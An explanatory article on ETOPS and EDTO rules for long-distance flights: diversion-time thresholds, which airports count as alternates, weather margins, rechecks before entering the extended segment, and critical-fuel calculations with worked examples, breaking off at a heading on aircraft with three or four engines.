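# ETOPS diversion-time limits, alternate airports and fuel reserves, and what they suggest for approving AI plans

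## What do the diversion-time and alternate-airport rules require?

ETOPS is a set of aviation rules for flights that go beyond a set flying time from an airport where the aircraft could land. The letters first referred to twin-engine aircraft and now stand for "extended operations" in United States law. Under ETOPS and separate rules on alternate airports and reserve fuel, a flight may depart only if the aircraft can still land safely should the plan fail.

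An airliner with a fault cannot stop where it is, as a train can. It must reach a long enough runway before its fuel runs out. If the crew started looking for one only after an engine failed in mid-ocean, there might be none in range. Airlines therefore choose alternate airports before take-off, as part of dispatch, the formal release of a flight under a checked plan.

The plan includes three reserves. The first is an airport within reach along the route, for trouble far from both ends of the flight, such as an engine failure or smoke in the cabin. The second is a destination alternate, usually not far from the planned airport, in case fog or a blocked runway closes the destination. The third is enough fuel to reach either airport. None of these can replace another. For example, a flight from California to Hawaii can have a good destination alternate on the next island and still be more than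 two hours from any runway at its midpoint.

ETOPS is mostly about that midpoint. A diversion means leaving the planned route to land somewhere other than the destination. FAA (2007), the rule with which the US Federal Aviation Administration turned two decades of guidance into regulation, lists four factors that decide whether a flight far from airports is safe: the risk of losing critical engine thrust, the risk of further failures during a diversion, the distance to the airport, and the conditions on arrival. The planner fully controls only the distance on the day of the flight.

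### From minutes to miles

Regulators express that distance as a diversion time, the flying time to an airport in still air at an approved speed with one engine shut down. The eCFR's *Part 121—Operating Requirements*, the online text of the US airline rules, defines this one-engine-inoperative cruise speed as a speed within the aircraft's certified limits that the airline specifies and the FAA approves. Two airlines with the same aircraft can therefore have different approved speeds and cover different distances in the same diversion time. A faster speed covers more distance per minute, but the definition also applies to the speed used to calculate fuel reserves for a failed engine, and flying faster on the remaining engine generally burns more fuel per mile.

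The conversion itself is one multiplication:

distance = speed × minutes ÷ 60

At an illustrative 400 knots, an aircraft covers 400 nautical miles in 60 minutes and 1,200 nautical miles, or about 2,220 kilometres, in 180 minutes. AviTrader's *EASA certifies A330neo for “beyond 180 minutes” ETOPS* (2019) gives a diversion distance of around 2,000 nautical miles for the Airbus A330-900 at 285 minutes, which implies a speed of roughly 420 knots.

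On a map, the distance is the radius of a circle around each airport, and the aircraft may fly anywhere inside at least one circle. Going from 60 to 180 minutes triples the radius, which multiplies the area each airport covers by about nine. This is why a longer limit can open an ocean that had been mostly closed to twin-engine aircraft.

Because the rules assume still air, the circle doesn't change shape with every forecast, so an airline can draw it once and a regulator can check a proposed route months ahead. But the air over an ocean is rarely still, so "180 minutes" should be read as a distance expressed in units of time rather than a prediction of how long a diversion will take. The 400-knot aircraft would need about 212 minutes to cover its 1,200 miles against a steady 60-knot headwind, and about 157 minutes with the same wind behind it.

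Planners have to allow for wind where the actual duration of a diversion matters, as it does for cargo fire suppression, which protects the aircraft only for a fixed time. According to a summary of the 2007 US changes hosted by AeroSavvy (2015), airlines with up to 180 minutes' authority must keep the diversion time 15 minutes below the limit of the aircraft's most time-limited system. Beyond 180 minutes, they must correct the fire-suppression calculation for wind and temperature. Requiring the more detailed calculation only for longer diversions seems sensible, because wind adds more minutes the farther the aircraft has to fly.

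### Which airports count

US rules define an adequate airport as one that the airline may list with FAA approval because the aircraft can land there within its performance limits. The airport must also either meet the federal operating standards for civil airports, except those on rescue and firefighting, or be an active military airfield. The day's weather does not affect whether an airport is adequate.

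An ETOPS alternate is an adequate airport that the airline names in the dispatch release for a specific flight, after checking that the forecast there meets a required minimum. Planners measure from adequate airports to determine whether a flight counts as ETOPS. If it does, they need an ETOPS alternate within the permitted diversion time. When bad weather is widespread, fewer adequate airports may qualify as alternates.

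The definition of an ETOPS alternate applies to planning, where the rules ensure that at least one good option for diverting exists. The definition does not limit the captain's authority in flight, so a crew with a fire on board can go to any runway.

### When a flight needs special approval

US law sets the diversion-time thresholds in section 121.161, in the eCFR's *Subpart H—Aircraft Requirements*. An airline needs specific FAA approval to fly a twin-engine turbine aircraft over a route if even one point is more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, which makes it an ETOPS route. For a passenger aircraft with three or four engines, the threshold is 180 minutes. Routes that enter the polar areas, north of 78° N or south of 60° S, need approval however close the nearest airport is. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), makes clear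 that the rule has never been confined to water, and it applies equally over desert or tundra.

The federal definition of ETOPS, which Angle of Attack's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* reproduces, excludes all-cargo flights in aircraft with more than two engines. The polar rules still apply to those flights.

The 60-minute limit dates from 1953, when the concern was engine failure. By that reasoning, an aircraft with four engines has little need for it. A separate US rule, *§ 121.193 Airplanes* in the eCFR, covers the loss of two engines at once. An operator can comply by staying within 90 minutes of an airport at normal all-engine cruise, or by showing that the aircraft could still reach an airport with two engines out.

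The FAA extended ETOPS to three- and four-engine passenger aircraft in 2007 because many diversions have nothing to do with engines. A fire, a medical emergency or a loss of cabin pressure sends a four-engine aircraft to the nearest airport just as it does a twin. Before the change, US rules required aircraft with more than two engines to carry enough oxygen for a loss of pressure, but did not require the airline to work out the extra fuel needed to reach a diversion airport at low altitude. The FAA supported the change with one manufacturer's records, in which 33 of 73 losses of cabin pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000 happened on aircraft with more than two engines. Extra engines had therefore not eliminated the problem, though the risk can't be compared without knowing how many hours each group flew. The agency also found that twins and larger aircraft divert at comparable rates.

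European rules set the same 60-minute limit for larger twins. The UK CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.140 Maximum distance from an adequate aerodrome for two-engined aeroplanes*, which the UK inherited from the European Union, applies it to aircraft with 20 or more passenger seats in performance class A, which includes all multi-engine jets. Twins in that class with 19 seats or fewer have a 120-minute limit, and small jets can go up to 180 minutes with the regulator's approval.

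The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, leaves the exact diversion-time threshold to the country that supervises the airline. UK CAA's *Extended Diversion Time Operations (EDTO)* (2025) says the standards cover all turbine aircraft flying more than 60 minutes from an alternate airport, with a recommended threshold of 180 minutes for those with more than two engines.

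| Rules | Aircraft | Flying time before special approval | Speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Airline twins | 60 minutes | One engine shut down |
| United States | Passenger aircraft with more than two engines | 180 minutes | One engine shut down |
| UK, existing text | Class A twins, 20 or more seats | 60 minutes | One engine shut down |
| UK, existing text | Class A twins, 19 seats or fewer | 120 minutes (jets up to 180 with approval) | One engine shut down |
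| ICAO | Aircraft with more than two engines | 180 minutes recommended | All engines running |

The ICAO and American methods can convert the same time limit into different distances, which the last column does not make obvious. If a four-engine aircraft cruises at 480 knots on all engines and 440 on three, a 180-minute limit equals 1,440 nautical miles by ICAO's method and 1,320 by the American one.

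ICAO chose 180 minutes mostly because of precedent. UK CAA's *Extended Diversion Time Operations* (2025) includes a passage from ICAO's manual stating that nearly all long-range flights of the past 50 years had stayed within 180 minutes and had operated successfully without special criteria. That record is a decent reason to leave a working practice alone, but regulators came to justify the longer limits for twin-engine aircraft differently, by calculating how likely an aircraft is to be lost.

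### Two names and several rule-makers

The FAA introduced the term ETOPS in 1985 for twin-engine aircraft only and redefined it in 2007 because the name no longer fitted. ICAO switched to "extended diversion time operations", or EDTO, in 2012 for the same reason. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the two terms as equivalent in its draft guidance, *Annex x to ED Decision 2026/XXX/R*, and an aircraft certified for ETOPS would need no new certificate to fly under EDTO.

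ICAO sets standards but does not license airlines. Its member countries write the standards into their own law or formally declare that they differ, and the timing varies a lot. The FAA had covered passenger aircraft with more than two engines five years before ICAO did. EASA set out its version in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-03* (2023), and in February 2026 the Norwegian regulator, Luftfartstilsynet (2026), was still consulting on an EASA opinion that would replace ETOPS with EDTO. The European Commission decides whether to make such an opinion law. In July 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority confirmed that it would make the same switch, with legislation planned for later that year and twelve months for airlines to adapt.

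This would substantially affect some operators. The British draft's 180-minute threshold for aircraft with more than two engines includes freighters, which the American rule exempts. In *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-03*, an online discussion of the EU proposal, de Chauvigny de Blot (2025), writing as an operator of Boeing 747 freighters, expected a significant effect on flight planning, mainly because operators would have to account for time-limited systems such as fire suppression.

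### One approval for the aircraft, another for the airline

An airline generally needs two approvals from the regulator to fly a twin-engine aircraft beyond the threshold. The first is type design approval, which the manufacturer obtains for a combination of aircraft and engine. The second is operational approval, which covers one airline's use of that aircraft.

When approving an aircraft type, the regulator looks at whether the whole aircraft could survive a long diversion. The guidance that the FAA built into its 2007 rule called for at least three independent electrical generators. If the design relied on an auxiliary power unit, a small extra turbine that supplies power, the unit had to be able to start after hours in the cold at high altitude. FAA engineers also studied why engines of that type had shut down in service and listed the corrections and minimum equipment that every ETOPS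 aircraft of the type must have. US law exempts twin-engine aircraft that fly ETOPS only up to 75 minutes, and passenger aircraft built before 17 February 2015 that have more than two engines.

The airline has to show that it can keep the aircraft in that condition and plan flights accordingly, which requires a special maintenance programme, dispatch procedures and crew training. It makes sense to assess the aircraft and the airline separately because a good engine can still fail if it is poorly maintained, and even a careful airline can't fix a weak design. In practice the lower of the two limits applies, so an airline with 180-minute authority can't use the full diversion time of an aircraft approved for 285 minutes.

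The FAA expects airlines to plan for diversions of 180 minutes or less where they can, even when they have approval for longer ones. It accepts that longer diversions potentially carry more risk, and it ties most approvals beyond 180 minutes to a particular region.

### Preclude and protect

The FAA sums up the purpose of ETOPS as "preclude and protect", meaning to prevent diversions and make sure that any that do happen end safely. Prevention comes mainly from engine design, testing and maintenance, and protection comes from flight planning. The crew must know the alternates and their weather, be able to reach dispatchers and air traffic control, and have enough fuel to reach an alternate. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) describes the planning as fairly straightforward, with the route inside the approved diversion time and enough fuel on board for specified failures along the way.

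Better engines mainly help prevent diversions, and they can prevent only some of them. Passengers would have heart attacks at the same rate even if engines never failed. Every ETOPS flight must therefore have an alternate airport within reach and enough fuel to get there, though the great majority never need them. The reliability record determines how far away that airport may be.

The rules also cover the care of passengers after landing. For ETOPS flights beyond 180 minutes and for polar flights, the airport data that a US airline keeps must include facilities at or near each airport that can shelter the passengers and look after them. An airliner that lands safely at an Arctic airfield in January may have 300 people on board in indoor clothes. For ETOPS flights beyond 180 minutes, US airlines also need a second communication system that can carry immediate satellite voice calls where the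 service exists.

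## How is a usable airport kept within reach along the whole route?

Planners draw circles around airports, keep the route inside the circles, and check that each airport they are counting on will be usable when the aircraft might need it.

Suppose a twin-engine aircraft is flown by an airline with approval for 120-minute diversions, at an approved speed of 400 knots on one engine. It leaves the Canadian coast over St John's, Newfoundland, and reaches Shannon in Ireland 1,685 nautical miles later. Assume that the airline's list of adequate airports around this stretch of ocean contains only St John's, Shannon, Keflavik in Iceland and Lajes in the Azores, though real lists are longer. Distances are in nautical miles along the shortest path, and the example ignores wind at first.

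### Circles and equal-time points

The planner first draws a circle with a radius of 400 miles, or 60 minutes' flying, around every adequate airport. The aircraft leaves the St John's circle at the ETOPS entry point and enters the Shannon circle at the exit point, 885 miles later. The flight needs ETOPS alternates between those two points, so the planner draws circles with a radius of 800 miles, or 120 minutes' flying, around the airports that could serve as alternates.

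The larger circles around St John's and Shannon leave a gap of 85 miles in mid-ocean, which Keflavik covers because it is about 760 miles from the middle of the track.

The crew also need to know which airport to head for if something fails, so the planner marks equal-time points, places on the route where two airports are the same flying time away. Before the first point the aircraft would turn back to St John's, between the first and second it would go to Keflavik, and after the second it would continue to Shannon.

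| Point on the track | Miles past St John's | Closest alternate | Diversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | 400 | St John's | 60 minutes |
| First equal-time point | 790 | St John's or Keflavik | 119 minutes |
| Second equal-time point | 981 | Keflavik or Shannon | 106 minutes |
| Exit point | 1,285 | Shannon | 60 minutes |

The longest diversion on this plan takes 119 minutes, so the flight is legal with a minute to spare.

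A related rule covers the start of the flight. If the weather in New York is good enough for take-off but too poor for landing, an aircraft that loses an engine after departure can't return there. The eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* therefore require the release to name another airport within one hour of the departure airport for a twin, or two hours for an aircraft with three or more engines, calculated in still air with one engine shut down.

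### What happens without Keflavik

If the forecast for Keflavik is too poor for the airline to use it, the gap in the middle of the ocean reopens. St John's and Shannon are both 842 miles, or 126 minutes, from the midpoint, and Lajes is 125 minutes away. At a normal cruising speed of 480 knots, the aircraft would spend about 11 minutes outside every 120-minute circle, so the dispatcher could not release the flight on this track.

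If the weather at Lajes is acceptable, the dispatcher could bend the track about 50 miles south at the midpoint. This would bring it inside the Lajes circle and add only about three miles to the crossing. An airline with 180-minute approval could keep the original track and rely on St John's and Shannon alone. The FAA also grants 138-minute approvals to airlines that otherwise have 120 minutes, and 138 minutes would be enough here. In Europe, EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…* would let an airline ask for the same 15% increase on specific routes, for individual flights that have no alternate within the usual limit. The airline would have to show that the longer diversion did not reduce the overall safety of the operation.

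How much an alternate matters therefore depends on where the other airports are and on the airline's diversion-time limit. Losing Keflavik stops this flight, but it would barely affect the same aircraft flown under a 180-minute approval. On a route without an alternate like Lajes to the south, the detour could be much longer.

Wind changes which airport the crew should choose. When both alternates are on the track, the position of the equal-time point is:

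distance from the airport behind = D × R ÷ (R + O)

Here D is the distance between the two airports, R is the ground speed returning to the airport behind, and O is the ground speed continuing to the airport ahead. With a 50-knot wind from the west, the diverting aircraft would fly at 350 knots back towards St John's and 450 knots towards Shannon. The equal-time point moves from 842 miles past St John's to 737. A crew that lost an engine at the geographical midpoint would reach Shannon in 112 minutes but need 144 to get back to St John's.

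The time from the equal-time point is still 126 minutes, because wind blowing straight along the track adds as much to one ground speed as it takes from the other. The wind moves the point but doesn't make the worst diversion longer. These effects no longer cancel if there is a crosswind or an alternate is well off the track. The planner also has to calculate separate equal-time points for different failures, because an aircraft that has lost cabin pressure flies lower and usually slower than one that has only lost an engine.

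### How an airport qualifies for the day

The eCFR requires an airline choosing ETOPS alternates to consider all adequate airports within its diversion time. Airbus worried that this would force airlines to pay to make every one of those airports fit for a diversion. The FAA replied in 2007 that an airline only has to identify which of its approved airports qualify for the flight. The FAA's later guidance tells planners to start with the airports closest to the route.

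The runway must be long enough for the aircraft, given the airport's altitude, the wind and the state of the surface that day. Reports from the airport must also show that a safe landing is possible. Japan Airlines pointed out that an airport might be closed when the dispatcher is planning but working normally a few hours later, and asked the FAA to use expected conditions instead. The FAA kept the requirement for actual reports but said it did not mean to exclude an airport that would be open when the aircraft might need it.

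The airport also needs rescue and firefighting cover, which ICAO grades in categories by aircraft size. The FAA requires at least category 4 at every ETOPS alternate. Firefighters can come from a nearby town if they are in place when the aircraft lands. For diversions beyond 180 minutes, the aircraft must also stay within its authorised diversion time of an adequate airport with category 7 cover or better.

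Category 4 fire cover is a low standard for a long-haul airliner, since it is meant for much smaller aircraft. The FAA first proposed category 7 at every alternate used beyond 180 minutes, and the US pilots' union ALPA wanted it at all ETOPS alternates. The airline association IATA objected that this could force airlines to choose airports farther from the route, and Qantas said that no ETOPS incident had ever needed the fire service. The FAA settled on requiring at least one better-equipped airport within reach. That seems a reasonable compromise, because flying longer with a fire on board could easily do more harm than landing at an airport with a smaller fire crew.

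The draft European rule is similar. EASA would require an alternate airport to be available at the expected time of use, with air traffic services, lighting, communications, weather reporting, navigation aids and emergency services. The airport would also need at least one instrument approach, which is a published procedure for reaching the runway in poor visibility.

### Weather margins

An ordinary landing minimum is the worst weather, mainly in terms of cloud height and visibility, in which the crew may attempt an approach. To plan on using an airport as an ETOPS alternate, the airline needs a forecast better than that minimum. The FAA explains that this margin is needed because weather varies. The dispatcher chooses the airport hours before anyone might land there, so the plan has to allow for the weather getting somewhat worse.

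The table gives the FAA's standard figures and those in the European ETOPS rule that EASA's draft would replace. A precision approach guides the aircraft vertically as well as sideways, usually by radio beams from an instrument landing system (ILS). Category II and III versions allow landings in lower cloud and thicker fog.

| Rules | Approach available | Forecast cloud ceiling | Forecast visibility |
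|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One navigation facility | Landing minimum + 400 ft | Landing minimum + 1,600 m |
| United States | Two facilities, serving different suitable runways | Higher of the two minimums + 200 ft | Higher of the two minimums + 800 m |
| United States | Category II ILS | 300 ft | 1,200 m |
| United States | Category III ILS | 200 ft | 800 m, or 550 m measured along the runway |
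| Europe | Precision approach | Landing minimum + 200 ft | Landing minimum + 800 m |
| Europe | Non-precision or circling approach | Landing minimum + 400 ft | Landing minimum + 1,500 m |

Suppose Keflavik had one usable ILS, with a landing minimum of 200 feet and 800 metres. The American margin would require a forecast ceiling of at least 600 feet and visibility of at least 2,400 metres, while the European margin would require 400 feet and 1,600 metres. The American figures fall to the European ones if there is a second approach to a different runway, which makes sense because a broken transmitter or a blocked runway would then be less likely to close the airport. The figures came from an advisory committee, and because they are round numbers, they seem to be based more on judgement than on a calculation of typical forecast errors.

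Forecasts often include conditional statements, such as a 40% probability of fog or a temporary drop in the cloud base. The FAA lets planners ignore these unless they would take the weather below the landing minimum itself. Keflavik could therefore qualify despite a 40% chance of a 400-foot ceiling, but the planner would have to consider a 40% chance of a 100-foot one. The forecast wind, including gusts, must also be within the aircraft's operating limits.

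EASA's draft would delete the separate European table and apply the general planning rule for alternates. It would let airlines use the lower Category II and III minimums only if the aircraft type can still fly such an approach after the failures that would cause an engine-out diversion. Otherwise, the failure that forces the diversion could also disable the automatic landing system the aircraft needs to land in fog.

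### The time window

For most alternates, US rules require the forecast weather to be good enough at the time the flight would arrive. An ETOPS alternate has no single arrival time, because the crew might divert to it from different points along the route. The eCFR text therefore requires the forecast weather to be good enough from the earliest to the latest possible landing time.

Suppose the aircraft in the example passes St John's at 03:00. It would reach the first equal-time point at about 04:39, and if it then diverted to Keflavik with both engines running, it could land at about 06:18. It would reach the second equal-time point at about 05:03, and a diversion from there on one engine would end at about 06:49. Keflavik must therefore have acceptable weather from 06:18 to 06:49, and for longer if the planner allows for a slower diversion at low altitude. The existing European rule adds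 an hour after the latest possible landing, which would extend the window to 07:49.

If the flight leaves New York two hours late, the window moves by two hours, and an airport that qualified under the original plan may no longer qualify.

### The recheck before the entry point

The aircraft reaches the entry point about three hours after leaving New York, and by then there is usually a newer forecast. US rules let the flight continue past that point only if the weather at every required ETOPS alternate is forecast to be acceptable throughout its window. This second check partly answers Qantas's complaint, made during the FAA's rulemaking, that older forecasts are more likely to be wrong. The airline must also review the alternates and tell the crew of any changes since departure.

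At this stage, the forecast only has to meet the ordinary landing minimum, without the extra margin. Suppose Keflavik needed a forecast ceiling of 600 feet before take-off, and its forecast has since fallen from 700 feet to 400. The flight may continue because crews can land there with a ceiling of 200 feet. The margin was meant to allow for this kind of deterioration, and applying it again in the air would turn flights back when their alternates were still usable.

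If the new forecast is for a 100-foot ceiling, Keflavik no longer qualifies as an alternate. The dispatcher can amend the release to add another alternate, and must record the change. The eCFR text allows any qualifying airport within the longest diversion time the airline could have used for that flight. An airline that planned on 120 minutes but has approval for 180 on the route could therefore switch to the longer limit and rely on St John's and Shannon, if the aircraft has enough fuel and its time-limited systems last long enough. Otherwise the crew could take the southern track and use Lajes. If no solution is available, the aircraft may not enter the extended segment, and the crew would have to reroute, turn back or land.

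The FAA tells airlines to recheck landing distances, airport services and facilities as well as the weather. If the aircraft has developed a fault, the dispatcher must update the flight plan where necessary before it reaches the entry point.

### After the entry point

Once the aircraft has passed the entry point, the FAA does not require the crew to turn back if the weather at an alternate falls below the landing minimum or something blocks its runway. The captain, working with the dispatcher where appropriate, must choose the safest course, which may be to turn back, head for a different alternate or carry on.

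This leaves a gap in the protection, though a small one in the example. If Keflavik closes just after the entry point, the aircraft will be more than 120 minutes from an alternate for about 11 minutes, and the longest diversion will be six minutes over the limit. Turning back would take the passengers away from London to avoid a danger that would arise only if something else also failed in those 11 minutes. The closure would matter much more on a route where one island airport covers a thousand miles of ocean. ALPA pointed out that some flights may have only one choice of diversion airport, and asked for those airports to have the facilities to support a diversion safely.

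Under FAA guidance, the captain should have information on the weather and facilities at the airports listed on the dispatch release and at other usable airports along the route. During the flight, the captain and dispatcher should watch for changes that would make an airport unsuitable.

### Commercial pressure

One objection raised in 2003, while the FAA was still working on its rule, was that commercial pressure might lead crews to accept doubtful alternates. Rejecting an airport can mean a longer route, less cargo or a cancelled flight, and a doubtful alternate usually causes no trouble because most flights never divert.

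The rules' main safeguard is to leave little to discretion before departure. An airport that does not meet the weather minimums cannot be listed on the dispatch release, however confident the captain is. On scheduled airline flights, a dispatcher who is thoroughly familiar with the weather along the route must also authorise the flight. After take-off, the captain may not continue towards an airport if the captain or the dispatcher believes the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the captain sees no safer option.

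A strict time limit can add to the pressure by favouring a poor airport just inside the limit over a good one just outside it. The Joint Aviation Authorities, the European body that preceded EASA, asked the FAA to allow longer diversion times so that airlines could disregard substandard airports. The FAA refused because stretching the limit whenever it was inconvenient would defeat its purpose. It said that airlines should not list an airport as an alternate if it fails the minimum standards, and that a captain in flight could still go on to a better airport if that was at least as safe as landing sooner.

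These answers work fairly well for airports that fail a measurable test, but less well for an airport that narrowly passes every test and still worries the crew. The decision to continue after losing an alternate in mid-ocean is also a matter of judgement, so commercial pressure could still affect it.

### Landing after an engine shutdown

When one engine of a twin-engine plane shuts down, the captain must land at the nearest suitable airport. If this happens 1,000 miles past St John's, Shannon is 103 minutes away in still air and Keflavik is 105. London is 320 miles beyond Shannon, which adds about 48 minutes on one engine.

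After one engine fails, the FAA does not let the crew fly past the nearest suitable airport just because they have enough fuel to reach London, the airline has mechanics there, or the passengers want to go there. The aircraft has only one engine left, and every extra minute in the air is another minute in which that engine could fail.

The captain must decide which airports are suitable. The factors the FAA lists include the condition of the aircraft, the weather, nearby terrain, the runway surface, rescue services and the captain's familiarity with the airport. When the flying times to Shannon and Keflavik differ by only two minutes, a strong crosswind at Shannon could easily make Keflavik the better choice. The captain can also choose an airport that is not on the dispatch release.

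An aircraft with three or four engines has more freedom after losing one than a twin-engine aircraft does. The captain may continue past the nearest suitable airport if that is as safe as landing there, but the FAA advises the captain to consider the effect of another problem, such as a second engine failure or a passenger falling ill while the crew are already busy. When the diversion is unrelated to the engines, as with a fire or a medical emergency, the best course depends on the nature of the emergency.

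### Looking after the passengers

Besides keeping data on shelter at remote airports, a US airline must have a specific passenger recovery plan for each ETOPS alternate it uses for diversions beyond 180 minutes, and for designated diversion airports in the polar areas. The London flight would not need a recovery plan.

The FAA had first proposed requiring a plan for every approved en-route alternate, whether or not the flight was ETOPS. Airbus, KLM and others argued that this would create paperwork for airports where passengers were in no danger, and the agency agreed that general contingency planning was enough for most places. It also exempted all-cargo flights. But it rejected a request from FedEx and IATA to allow regional plans instead of airport-specific ones, because it doubted that a regional plan could handle extreme climates.

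The FAA generally accepts a plan to get everyone out within 48 hours. Until then, the airline must be able to provide shelter and food, and in harsher places it may also need to arrange medical care, communications and another way out. IATA wanted the aircraft's own equipment, such as blankets and dinghies, to count toward these provisions. The FAA accepted blankets for short-term comfort but not a plan that relied on the cabin as long-term shelter. At a polar airport, someone must also be able to move a disabled aircraft off the runway so that the aircraft sent to collect the passengers can land.

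## How much fuel must be carried for a diversion from the worst point?

US rules require every ETOPS flight to carry enough fuel to reach an alternate airport after a serious failure at the worst point of the route. Planners call this failure case the critical fuel scenario. The worst point is usually an equal-time point.

Section 121.646, in the eCFR, requires the planner to calculate the diversion fuel for three different failures and carry enough for the most demanding:

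- The cabin loses pressure, and the aircraft descends to a safe altitude with all its engines running.
- The cabin loses pressure and an engine fails at the same moment. The aircraft descends to a safe altitude and continues at the approved one-engine speed.
- An engine fails but the cabin holds its pressure. The aircraft descends only as far as its one-engine cruise altitude.

### Why a loss of pressure usually needs the most fuel

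At normal cruising altitude the air is too thin to keep people conscious. On most airliners the passengers' emergency oxygen would run out long before the end of an ocean diversion, so the crew must descend to about 10,000 feet, where people can breathe the outside air. The air there is more than twice as dense as at 35,000 feet, so the aircraft meets more drag, flies more slowly and burns more fuel per mile.

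The altitude depends on the oxygen supply. Qantas complained during the rulemaking that many aircraft carry enough passenger oxygen to stay at 14,000 feet, and the FAA replied that its rule would allow them to. An aircraft that can stay higher needs less diversion fuel.

After an engine failure alone, the aircraft can stay well above 10,000 feet. In *ETOPS Critical fuel scenario*, an online forum discussion, pilots quote official guidance that this case is rarely the limiting one and that some operators leave it out of their dispatch calculations. Pilots replying to zeroc8 (2025) in *ETOPS ETP Calculation*, another forum thread, said the worst case is normally a loss of pressure with all engines running. This is possible because, at low altitude, one engine working hard can use slightly less fuel than two engines at low power. An airline with a fast approved one-engine speed could get the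 opposite result.

Qantas also questioned the need to plan for a double failure, since most engine failures happen at high thrust, such as during take-off. The FAA kept the requirement because one event can cause both failures. An engine that breaks apart can throw fragments through the cabin wall, as had already happened.

The FAA requires an airline to use the same one-engine speed in a given area for drawing the circles on the map and calculating the fuel, though the airline might prefer a high speed to make the circles large and a low one for the fuel calculation.

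### The allowances

The planner must then add several allowances to the diversion fuel.

| Allowance | What the US rule requires |
|---|---|
| Wind forecast error | Fuel for headwinds 5% stronger, or tailwinds 5% weaker, than forecast. Without an FAA-accepted wind forecast, 5% of the diversion fuel |
| Icing | The larger of two amounts: fuel for flying with ice on the airframe during 10% of the forecast icing period, or fuel for running the anti-ice systems throughout it |
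| Engine deterioration | 5% more fuel, unless the airline monitors how its aircraft's fuel consumption worsens in service |
| Auxiliary power unit | The unit's own fuel, if the aircraft needs it as a power source |
| Holding | 15 minutes at 1,500 feet above the alternate airport |
| Approach and landing | One instrument approach and a landing |

An airline that monitors deterioration must still load fuel to cover any it finds. If there is no reliable icing forecast, FAA guidance lets planners assume icing based on temperature and humidity, for example when the outside air is between 0 and −20 °C and the relative humidity is at least 55%.

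The allowances for wind and icing used to be larger. Guidance from the 1980s added 5% to the total fuel for wind errors and assumed that ice would build up throughout the diversion. The FAA reduced both in 2007 because wind forecasts had improved and Canadian research had found that continuous icing was very unlikely on a long flight segment. The rule has not changed in substance since then. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes; Technical Amendment* (2010) only corrected a cross-reference.

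### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real aircraft. A twin-engine aircraft with 180-minute approval flies between two airports 1,920 nautical miles apart, on opposite sides of a cold ocean. These airports are also its only ETOPS alternates. The headwind is a steady 40 knots at every altitude.

The approved one-engine speed is 400 knots at the one-engine cruise altitude. At 10,000 feet, the same reading on the airspeed indicator gives a true speed of about 320 knots because the air is denser. For simplicity, this example also uses 320 knots at 10,000 feet with both engines running.

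| Failure | Altitude | Speed through the air | Time to either alternate | Fuel flow | Diversion fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure lost, both engines running | 10,000 ft | 320 kt | 3 h | 5,000 kg/h | 15,000 kg |
| Pressure and one engine lost | 10,000 ft | 320 kt | 3 h | 4,800 kg/h | 14,400 kg |
| One engine lost | 24,000 ft | 400 kt | 2 h 24 min | 4,500 kg/h | 10,800 kg |

The equal-time point for a loss of pressure is 1,080 miles from the departure airport and 840 from the destination. For an engine failure alone, it is 24 miles closer to the departure airport, because the aircraft flies faster and the wind affects it less. For ETOPS purposes, this route is never more than 144 minutes from an airport, but a diversion after a loss of pressure would take 180 minutes.

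Losing pressure with both engines running needs the most fuel, so the planner adds the allowances to that figure.

| Item | Fuel |
|---|---|
| Diversion at 10,000 ft | 15,000 kg |
| Headwind of 42 knots instead of 40 | 110 kg |
| Anti-ice systems for one hour of forecast icing | 200 kg |
| Deterioration, with no monitoring programme | 770 kg |
| Auxiliary power unit, not needed here | 0 kg |
| Holding for 15 minutes at 4,000 kg/h | 1,000 kg |
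| Approach and landing | 400 kg |
| **Total** | **17,480 kg** |

The planner compares this total with the fuel that would be on board anyway. At the equal-time point, the aircraft is two hours from its destination at normal cruise and needs 9,600 kg to get there. If its ordinary reserves are 6,000 kg, it has 15,600 kg on board and is 1,880 kg short. The airline must load at least that much extra, plus the fuel needed to carry the added weight.

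A diversion after an engine failure alone would need about 13,000 kg of fuel, including allowances, which the aircraft already has. On this flight, it carries the extra fuel only in case the cabin loses pressure.

If the destination were 400 miles beyond the far alternate, the aircraft would have about 4,600 kg more fuel on board at the same point, and the shortfall would disappear. Extra diversion fuel therefore tends to matter most on flights that end soon after crossing the ocean, because flights that continue far inland will often have enough already.

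### Is the wind allowance too small?

The British pilots' union BALPA thought the FAA's new wind allowance was too optimistic. It cited an ICAO standard of a 20% forecasting error and pointed out that fuel gauges are typically accurate only to 1–1.5%. It asked for an overall margin of at least 3% of the diversion fuel. The UK CAA wanted the FAA either to keep the old 5% or to base any reduction on historical data and proof that the airline was using the improved forecasts. Qantas supported the reduction.

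In the worked example, the new allowance is 110 kg and the old one would be 750 kg. If the headwind were 20% stronger than forecast, the aircraft would need about 440 kg more fuel, which is almost exactly the 3% that BALPA wanted. The holding fuel could cover what the new allowance did not, but that would leave less for a delay on arrival.

The FAA rejected both requests, citing better forecasts and nearly two decades of ETOPS experience. The forecasts are the stronger argument, since airlines had gained much of that experience while carrying the larger allowance. The agency did accept Transport Canada's point that it should check the forecasts for aircraft able to divert above 15,000 feet. The FAA said that margins of up to the standard 5% would be appropriate if the forecasts proved not accurate enough.

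### The European version

European guidance, in EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 21*, uses the same three failures, 15 minutes of holding, and allowances for wind and icing. It adds 5% for deterioration if the airline has no monitoring data. It sets the altitude after a loss of pressure at 10,000 feet, or higher if there is enough oxygen.

Under the European text, which is more explicit about how to use the result, the airline compares the critical fuel with what would be on board at the most critical point under the ordinary rules, and adds fuel only if there is a shortfall. The planner must also allow for terrain and closed airspace on the way to the alternate, and for any extra fuel the aircraft burns because of permitted defects or missing parts. EASA offers its method as one acceptable way to comply, so an airline may propose another, whereas the American fuel requirements are in the regulation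 itself.

### Aircraft with three or four engines

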